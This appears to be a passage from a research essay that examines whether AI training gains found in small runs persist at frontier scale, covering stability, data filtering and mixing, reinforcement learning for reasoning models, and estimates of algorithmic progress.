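Stability is especially hard to test in short runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more reliable, a benefit that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. With their default batch size, a run with 3.6 million parameters lasts about 4,400 steps, while Llama 3 405B took about a million. Suppose a component has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure at each step, regardless of model size. The small run has about a 4 percent chance of showing a failure, while the large run should have about ten. A few hundred small runs would probably reveal the problem, but not if it occurs only in large models or late in training.

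## Data curation: whether gains found in small runs persist at frontier scale

The methods discussed so far change how a model learns from its text, but developers can also change the text itself. In small training runs, recent improvements in data have saved more compute than the small changes to the Transformer. This saving may not carry over to the largest runs, because strict selection leaves less text and large runs need far more of it.

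### How developers curate text

Curation usually starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A research copy called DCLM-Pool holds everything collected before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. Developers first extract the text of each page from its code, ideally without menus and advertisements. Simple rules then discard pages that are in the wrong language, repeat the same lines, or lack ordinary words such as "the" and "with". Deduplication removes copies, since the same news story can appear on thousands of sites. A quality classifier, often a small and fast model, scores the remaining pages, and developers keep the highest-scoring ones. The last step is mixing, which sets the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources.

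These steps remove nearly all the data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied published filters to a random sample of DCLM-Pool. Keeping only English text left 28 percent of the tokens. The full set of rules behind the RefinedWeb dataset left 13 percent. Adding deduplication and a quality classifier, as in DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1 percent.

Some newer filters use a large language model to grade pages. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens selected this way did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection from the same web datasets.

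### How researchers compare datasets

Researchers compare two datasets by training the same small model on each and testing the trained models on the same outside material, usually benchmarks and sometimes a fixed collection of text. They can't compare the loss that each model reaches on its own dataset, because a model trained on nearly identical spam pages, which are easy to predict, would have a very low loss and be useless.

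Small models are often evaluated on OLMES, a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, general knowledge and common sense. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated training runs with different random starting weights and text order, and found that scores on most tasks could vary with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. The choice of benchmark also favours some datasets, because training on text that resembles the questions improves scores most.

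### Gains from data and from model design

In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers directly compared progress from model recipes with progress from datasets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

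The researchers trained combinations of model recipes and datasets on budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looked for the best model size for each combination at each budget, and scored the models on OLMES. They then measured how much less compute a newer version needed to match the score of the 2019 version trained with 10^19 FLOP. Newer datasets reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 per year), and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year). All the recipes are Transformers, so the 3.7 excludes the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

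Changing the training recipe and the data together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, well below the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. The 1.57-fold gain compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44-fold. The newer recipes therefore added little when the data was already new.

This fits poorly with another result. The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. They concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. But if most of the variance comes from the datasets, the remaining 12 percent could include an interaction that is large relative to the modest effect of the recipes. Noise also contributes to that 12 percent, since each combination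 had only one run.

The researchers give several reasons the model gain could be too low. Their runs were too small to benefit from changes that help at large scale or with long texts. Many changes to model design also prevent failures in large runs or make finished models cheaper to use, and a compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP reflects neither benefit. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty in the model gains is larger than their error bars.

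The data gain depends on which dataset represents each year, and on a benchmark suite of fairly easy questions in English. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with such questions. The experiment also left out synthetic text and text that companies commission from experts.

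The researchers suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. But the advantage of later datasets over OpenWebText could grow with scale, because they are larger as well as cleaner. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has enough for that, so the larger size of later datasets helps little. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs 58 billion tokens, so it would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times.

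### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

The result agrees with a prediction by Beren Millidge, whom Epoch AI credits with the best argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge argued in 2025 that developers had moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. One of his examples is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture. Spending on data supports the same view, since companies that produce training data for AI developers have revenues of around a billion dollars each. Millidge proposed testing this by training both old and new recipes on both old and new data, and expected the data to account for most of the gain.

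The September experiment supports his claim at small scale but tested only part of it. Its datasets are mostly selections from the web, while his claim relies heavily on synthetic text and on material that experts write for particular tasks. Gains from such material are also harder to interpret, because scores can rise faster than general ability if developers choose text because it resembles the benchmarks.

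Epoch AI finds the case for synthetic data and distillation (training a model on another model's output) the strongest part of the argument. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, from which DistilBERT was distilled. Some estimates of progress try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast gains, so Epoch AI doubts that better data alone explains those gains. It still thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

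### How a strict filter makes a large run repeat its text

Applying the DCLM-Baseline filters to all of DCLM-Pool leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens. A looser filter that kept 13 percent of the pool would leave 31 trillion. The table shows how many times a training run that follows the Chinchilla rule would go through each dataset.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Passes, strict filter | Passes, looser filter |
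|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 5.8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 trillion | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 11 | 1.3 |

The shortage begins at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers who train smaller models on more text reach it with less compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would go through the strictly filtered text about 11 times.

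Repeated text is less useful for training than new text. Mohri and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns after about four passes. The strict filter could therefore perform clearly better than the looser one at 10^19 FLOP, where no page is repeated, but worse at 5 × 10^26. Its gain would shrink with scale, and a laboratory that tested both filters only in small runs would not see this.

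A real laboratory has more text than this example allows, because it can add newer web pages, books, code and synthetic text. But DCLM-Pool contains many copies of the same pages, so its 240 trillion tokens overstate how much distinct text a looser filter would recover.

### How the best filter depends on compute

Researchers had described this conflict between quality and quantity before anyone tested it on unfiltered web text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) considers a developer with a fixed budget who can train on the best sixth of the data six times or the best half twice. It models how useful data of each quality is at first and how quickly that value falls with repetition, and concludes that the right choice depends on compute. According to Mohri and colleagues, the 2024 study's evidence came from models that connect images and text. They also cite a 2025 study by Fang and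 colleagues in which repeating a small, good dataset could beat using a larger, loosely filtered one on small budgets.

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filter at all. To create a shortage of text without enormous training runs, they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and treated each as if it were the whole web. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of each sample, repeating the text many times and tuning the number of steps and the weight decay. For each version, they looked for the lowest loss achievable with any amount of compute, averaged over three fixed collections of cleaner text.

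With the smallest sample, the unfiltered text was the worst dataset at low compute and the best at high compute. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model still did clearly worse on the unfiltered text than on any of the four versions with looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so sooner.

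The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens of this sample, which is hardly enough to train a model. The researchers therefore tested that filter with 100 million tokens, about seven times its share, and the unfiltered text still did better.

Their explanation is that a large model can learn from poor text without confusing it with good text, while a small model has no capacity to spare. They tested this by adding web pages with the words in random order. The extra pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but most amounts helped the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training. A scrambled page still carries some information, since related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. This reasoning would not apply to false statements, but in a short check of pages on some exam subjects, those supporting the right answer far outnumbered those contradicting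 it.

The compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text rises as the supply of text grows. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered sample to beat RefinedWeb's filter when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion, and ten passes at 10 billion. The researchers projected this to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool in two ways, fixing either the number of tokens per parameter at 600 or the number of passes at four. Both projections put the overtaking point near 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they give for frontier pretraining and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

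Both projections depend on the same measured crossings, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the rule of six, the first describes a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool about 40 times, and the second describes a model ten times larger that goes through it four times. The ten-pass crossing took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the projection extends more than nine orders of magnitude beyond that. It also assumes that models are ordinary dense ones and that developers either keep or discard each page. Developers can instead show good pages more often than poor ones, or save the good ones for the end of training.

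Forethought cites the study as evidence that some gains that appear independent of scale may be small at the frontier. But if the projection is right, RefinedWeb's filter still beats no filter at 10^26 FLOP. Its gain would have to fall to 1, meaning no advantage, by 10^30 FLOP, but the study doesn't estimate how much remains at today's budgets. A stricter filter would probably lose to a looser one at a much smaller compute budget, because it would run out of text first.

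### Do small runs pick the right dataset?

To choose between two datasets, a laboratory only needs to know which one will produce the better model in the large run, not how much better it will be. Magnusson and colleagues, at the research institute Ai2, measured how often small runs correctly predict the better dataset. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets that differed in their sources, deduplication and filtering. The models had 4 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 tokens per parameter.

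For each pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the winner at a smaller model size also won at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each of these smaller runs used about a fiftieth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Some of the errors are probably near ties, where choosing the wrong dataset makes little difference. Many of the datasets' performance curves crossed between sizes, but the researchers found it difficult to tell real crossings from noise.

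Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting curves to results from several model sizes to predict when one dataset would overtake another. None made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. The slopes that would reveal a scale-dependent gain seem hard to measure from noisy benchmark scores.

How well small models predict the ranking of datasets at larger scale depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models using 100,000 times less compute predicted the ranking, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models predicted almost nothing. Small models also fail nearly every programming problem, so their scores can't separate the datasets. Measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct program instead raised accuracy in picking the better dataset from near chance to about 80 percent, but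 the same change didn't help with mathematics.

In these comparisons, both the small and large models were trained with standard settings for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that companies tune the settings of a large run to its data. They found that a slightly higher learning rate reversed the ranking of DCLM-Baseline and a more strictly deduplicated version of it. They also compared 23 datasets using small models with 70 to 125 million parameters and larger models tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models used the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. When the small models used learning rates far below the usual ones, it rose above 0.92.

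They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If a step with learning rate η follows the gradient g of the training loss, the loss on the test text changes by about

-η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where v is the gradient of the test loss and H describes how that loss curves. With a very small η, only the first term matters, and it measures how well learning from the training text also improves predictions on the test text. At ordinary learning rates the second term can change the order of the datasets.

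The low learning rate makes small tests more consistent, but the tests still don't show the effect of running short of text. Wang and colleagues trained on each dataset for only one pass and left repeated passes to future work. A strict filter could therefore rank first in all their small runs and still do worse than another filter in a run that needs ten passes over its data.

### Predicting the best mixture

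Work on data mixing has moved from assuming that the ranking of mixtures stays the same across scales to predicting how it changes. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes RegMix, which finds the best proportions on a small model and uses them for a large one. A related formula extends the Chinchilla law by letting only the irreducible loss depend on the mixture. Under this formula, the other terms are the same for every mixture, so the best mixture at one scale is the best at every scale.

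Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that the best mixture does change. As models grew, the best share of general-knowledge text rose and the shares of mathematics and code fell. Their formula for the loss is

L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^(α_i) · M^(β_i))

where M is model size, s_i is the share of the training mixture that teaches skill i, and C, K_i, α_i and β_i are fitted constants. Because each skill has its own exponent β_i, a larger model improves faster at some skills than at others, which shifts the best mixture.

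They fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active, and tested it on one with 55 billion, 1.2 billion of them active. The test covered mid-training, a late stage in which developers favour high-quality text. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the large model scored 49.6 with the best of many hand-designed mixtures tried on it directly, 51.4 with the best mixture from small models, and 53.2 with the new formula. Copying the small-model mixture, which ignores how the best mixture changes with scale, therefore gave half of the total improvement, although each 1.8-point gain is small enough that noise could account for some of it.

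*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models. A data mixture predicted for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens did better than the mixture that was best at 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, the prediction from small runs matched a mixture that other researchers had chosen using results from that scale. Small runs can therefore predict, at least over a modest range of sizes, a change in how mixtures rank if researchers model that change.

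### Does the size of the gain persist?

One dataset can remain better than another as scale increases while the size of its advantage changes. Under the formula in which the mixture affects only the irreducible loss, the better mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale, so its compute-equivalent gain grows with scale, as it does for sparsity in mixture of experts. Repeating data has the opposite effect and shrinks the gain. A filter with a tenfold gain in small runs might give a twofold gain at the frontier and still be the right choice, but multiplying frontier compute by ten would greatly overestimate its value.

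If gains from strict filtering shrink with scale, small developers benefit most from it. A university group training at 10^19 FLOP can get the full gain from a published filtered dataset because it won't run out of text. A large company has to keep finding or producing good text to get the same benefit.

The public evidence on both questions stops far below the frontier. The largest DataDecide runs used 7 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest controlled comparison that Magnusson and colleagues list is Pythia, which covered only two datasets, with runs of up to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 5,000 times larger than the largest Pythia run. The September 2026 experiment on the size of the gain stopped at 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the compute of such a run.

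Researchers could learn more without larger runs by repeating the September experiment with every dataset cut down in proportion, as Mohri and colleagues did with web text. Small runs would then have to repeat their text as often as frontier runs would. This would show how much of the twelvefold gain remains when text is repeated, but not how much of that gain a much larger model would still need.

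## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: a method that needs a capable base model

All the methods described so far improve pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, developers have also spent large amounts of compute on a later stage, in which the model practises solving problems. Forethought thinks this stage has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years. How much a model gains from this practice depends heavily on what it could already do.

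### How attempts become a training signal

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its first reasoning models. The researchers gave a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) questions with checkable answers and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program then graded the final answers but not the reasoning. It compared each answer with the correct one or, for programming questions, ran the code against a set of tests.

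The training then made successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The strength of the push on attempt i depends on its "advantage",

A_i = (r_i - mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 attempts at the same question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and that of each failure is -0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

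A base model that almost never succeeds therefore gets almost no signal. The table compares two models on questions of equal difficulty, using DeepSeek's 32 questions per training step.

| | Success rate of 1 in 10,000 | Success rate of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes in 16 attempts | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| Chance that at least one attempt succeeds | 0.16% | 81% |
| Questions per step that give a signal | 0.05 | 26 |

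The weaker model would learn something in only about one step out of twenty. To have an 81 percent chance of at least one success on each question, it would need about 17,000 attempts instead of 16, which would take roughly a thousand times the compute.

The signal also fades when the model almost always succeeds. At a success rate of 99 percent, only 15 percent of questions produce a failed attempt that the model can learn from. Unless developers find harder questions, the benefit of this training should therefore grow and then shrink as base models improve.

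A laboratory with a weak model can use easier questions or teach the model first. *CoScale-RL* (2026) takes the second approach. It collects worked solutions to problems the model can't solve, trains the model on them, and starts reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model solves it often enough.

### DeepSeek's large and small models

DeepSeek's main experiment started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without giving it worked solutions to imitate.

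Guo and colleagues first tried the method on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not use the extra reasoning well. The method began to work with a dense model of 32 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of 230 and 671 billion. A laboratory that could run only the two smallest models would have had good reason to abandon the method.

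The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with distillation. For the distillation, they fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, their finished reasoning model.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 40.2 |
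| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 22.3 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model made over 5 million attempts during reinforcement learning, yet it performed far worse than the same model trained for two or three passes over 800,000 examples from a larger model. It was evidently large enough to reason at the higher level, but reinforcement learning alone didn't get it there. Longer reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to build the larger model.

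*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) finds a similar difference for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which measures what a model can do at all, not just what it usually does. By this measure, the distilled model consistently outperformed the base model, while the model trained with reinforcement learning remained limited by what the base model could already do.

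### Small models that improved

The 7-billion-parameter model in the table is the same size as the dense model that failed. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math. Guo and colleagues don't explain why this model succeeded where the other failed. It probably succeeded because it specialises in mathematics and so solved enough problems at the start to get a signal to learn from. They give no score for the base model, so the exact gain from reinforcement learning is unknown.

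The researchers chose Qwen2-Math to test another explanation, that base models had already learned to reason by reading the output of other AI systems. DeepSeek-V3's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which the researchers say helped the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Qwen2-Math came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned from the output of reasoning models. Its success shows that such exposure isn't necessary, but doesn't show how much the exposure helped DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary worked mathematics may have provided much of the same benefit.

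Later projects made the method work on small models too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. In the paper's own longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of about 65 percent on mathematics problems held back from training.

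But Khatri and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on 32 billion tokens of reasoning examples, so it didn't have to discover how to write long reasoning, which DeepSeek's small models had failed to do. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can improve a small model that already reasons, but it gives little evidence about whether a small model can learn to reason only from feedback on whether its answers are right.

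### A better base model learns faster

The effects of a model's size are hard to separate from those of its earlier training when the training text is a large part of the web. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, with no ordinary language. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, using continuations sampled from a pretrained model. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only if every move was right.

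Researchers tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every size. The smallest model had 1/350 as many parameters as the dense model that failed on AIME, so the method has no fixed minimum size and requires only that the base model be capable enough at the task.

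Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by about the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C - log₁₀ C_ref)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the score at a reference budget C_ref. The slope B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The pretraining loss also predicted the score at a given level of reinforcement-learning compute. A model with more pretraining therefore started reinforcement learning with a higher score and improved faster.

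For the smallest model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5 to 32 percent, as the total budget grew. This suggests that the method becomes more valuable with scale, though Shen and colleagues don't convert it into a compute-equivalent gain. But when they allowed 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and the same compute often helped more when used for pretraining.

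Their results also qualify the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model already does. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the base model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

A language model with one billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. Versions with more pretraining, from 10 billion up to 200 billion tokens, scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. By the rule of six, the version with the most pretraining used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 100,000 times less than a run of 10^26. *Learning from Less* (2026) summarises similar evidence from a study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which larger models learned more from each example.

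### Predicting long runs from short ones

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of a reinforcement-learning run predicts the rest. For comparison, DeepSeek's main run took 101,000 GPU-hours, on older chips. They describe the success rate R on held-back problems with an S-shaped curve,

R - R₀ = (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. B has a different meaning here from the slope in the chess study. For their longest run, B was 1.7. With that value, a run that uses four times C_mid has made 91 percent of its possible gain, and one that uses ten times C_mid has made 98 percent. After that, only a change that raises the ceiling can help much.

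The predicted ceiling depends on the choice of formula. An ordinary power law, fitted to the first half of the longest run without its earliest part, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, close to where the run levelled off.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run accurately predicted the next 50,000. For a larger mixture of experts, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the run up to 45,000. Each prediction extends the same run with the same model by a factor of less than three. By comparison, the mixture-of-experts prediction by Tian and colleagues covered runs 17 and 120 times larger than those it was based on. Khatri and colleagues leave the question of how the curve changes with model size to future work, so a laboratory can't yet use their formula to predict a large model's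 ceiling from a small model.

They also measured which design choices raise the ceiling and which only help a run reach it sooner.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 52 to 61 percent in a basic recipe, little change in the final one | Slightly faster in the final recipe |
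| CISPO instead of DAPO, two formulas for the update | Higher in a basic recipe, little change in the final one | Faster |
| Sending new attempts and model updates continuously instead of in turns | Little change | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little change | Little change |

Longer responses and larger batches do worse early in a run and better later, so a laboratory that stopped its tests too soon would reject both. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the researchers had to improve it before they could run long tests.

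Some effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. The researchers reverted one choice at a time in the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions reached the same ceiling, within the margin of error of 2 percentage points, and differed mainly in speed. This resembles the small architectural changes in the Transformer, whose separate gains didn't multiply. The more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests but clearly helped the larger mixture-of-experts model, so somebody who had tested only the smaller model might have left it out.

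The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. This supports the idea that a better base model gains more from reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in architecture, and the one-sixth figure excludes pretraining compute.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated further in a simpler case, training agents from scratch to play two video games. The training settings they predicted from runs of at most 10^16 FLOP gave scores within about 2 percent of the best at 10^17 FLOP. They also predicted performance over a hundredfold increase in compute, but only after replacing the average game score, which didn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, with a rating based on how often one agent outscores another.

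In one of the games, the best model size fell at first as compute grew, although it rose overall. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that every task has a reliable scaling law. Their agents had no pretraining, so the experiment can't show how a base model affects the result.

### Why nobody has a gain-by-compute curve

Epoch AI has estimated that the step to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. If the gain depends on the base model, this estimate may not apply beyond the models and tests it was based on. Applying the tenfold figure to every model would overstate the benefit for a base model that hardly ever solves a problem, and could understate it for a more capable one.

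Companies don't publish the data needed to turn this single figure into a curve. Epoch AI's newsletter essay says there is too little public information about the compute spent after pretraining to work out a trend, and that existing estimates of algorithmic progress don't fully include improvements made at this stage.

Even with the data, the gain would be hard to define. If the old version of a method levels off at 52 percent and the new one at 61, the compute-equivalent gain at 61 percent is undefined. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. On a set of 2024 mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent and wrote 711 tokens. A comparison of training compute alone leaves out this extra compute.

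Forethought gives two more reasons why a clean experiment is difficult. Reinforcement learning comes after data selection and pretraining, and either could change the result. Its main value may also lie in how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of problems, which nobody has proposed a clear public way to measure. Forethought thinks it "rather likely" that the method is strongly scale-dependent, because it seems to work badly or not at all below some scale and to level off at much lower performance in small models. It calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

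The signal calculation and the chess experiment both give good reason to expect the gain to grow as weak base models improve. Neither shows how fast it grows near 10^26 FLOP, where models may already solve most of the available problems.

### Who can do the research

Researchers studying this method need a capable base model, but they don't have to train it themselves. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the reinforcement learning that followed used 3.75 percent as much compute, and DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek prepared for this run with experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the final model's total size. A university group that downloads a published base model can skip pretraining, which takes most of the compute,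 and might find a better training recipe with a few thousand GPU-hours per test.

Validating that recipe for a frontier model is harder, because a short run on a small model doesn't yet predict the best performance a large one can reach. Small developers can also benefit from distillation, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn from reasoning it would have been unlikely to discover itself. However, someone with a larger model must first produce that reasoning.

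## Estimates of algorithmic progress, recalculated

Researchers estimated the overall pace of algorithmic progress well before anyone measured how individual gains change with scale. They compare models from different years to find how much less training compute the newer ones needed for the same result. Most published estimates put this reduction between twofold and twentyfold a year. The estimates also start from different compute budgets and different older methods, which are rarely given alongside the headline figures.

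### The eight-month halving time

Ho and colleagues gathered results for over 400 language models and had enough detail to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection. The researchers fitted the Chinchilla loss formula to these scores with one addition. In their version, a model with N parameters from year Y performs as if it had

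N_eff = N · e^(α'(Y - Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α' is the yearly rate of improvement. The amount of training text grows in the same way at its own rate. Only the date affects the improvement, so the formula gives every laboratory equally good methods on a given day. It also makes those methods as useful in a run of 10^18 FLOP as in one of 10^24.

This fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Halving every eight months means progress of about 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 to get the often-quoted total of 22,000-fold. They started in 2014 because the earliest model whose compute they knew dates from that year. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same total for 2012 to 2023, but eight-month halvings over those eleven years would give about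 93,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues cautioned that they never observed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, in their data. They also warned that some methods may stop helping as models grow, while recent ones may do little in small models, so nobody should expect a tiny model with every modern method to match a large one. They tried three versions of the formula with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version, so the data don't show whether the curve shifted or steepened.

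The formula that Ho and colleagues prefer also limits what they could find out about the Transformer, because it assumes that the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale. They estimated that proportion at 4.6 percent, which gives a gain of 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25. The formula left little room for the gain to grow more than that. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, but it seems to come from an older comparison of translation systems that they cite.

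### How growing compute can look like invention

Economists estimate technical progress as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that estimates of algorithmic progress usually work the same way. They assume that

capability = A · T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and they attribute to A whatever compute doesn't explain. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case of scale-dependence:

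capability = min(A, T) · T

Here, better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough compute to use them. Suppose the level of algorithms, A, is already far above compute, T, and T grows fourfold in a year. Capability then rises 16-fold. A researcher using the standard formula divides this by the growth in compute and reports fourfold algorithmic progress, even though algorithms have not improved. This apparent progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

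Gundlach and colleagues found a growing gap between LSTMs and Transformers, which contradicts the standard formula within the range they tested. The paper calls their evidence against the formula conclusive, but that is too strong because the experiments ended at around 10^17 FLOP.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for long-run estimates because models soon reach the top score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score is an S-shaped function of the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

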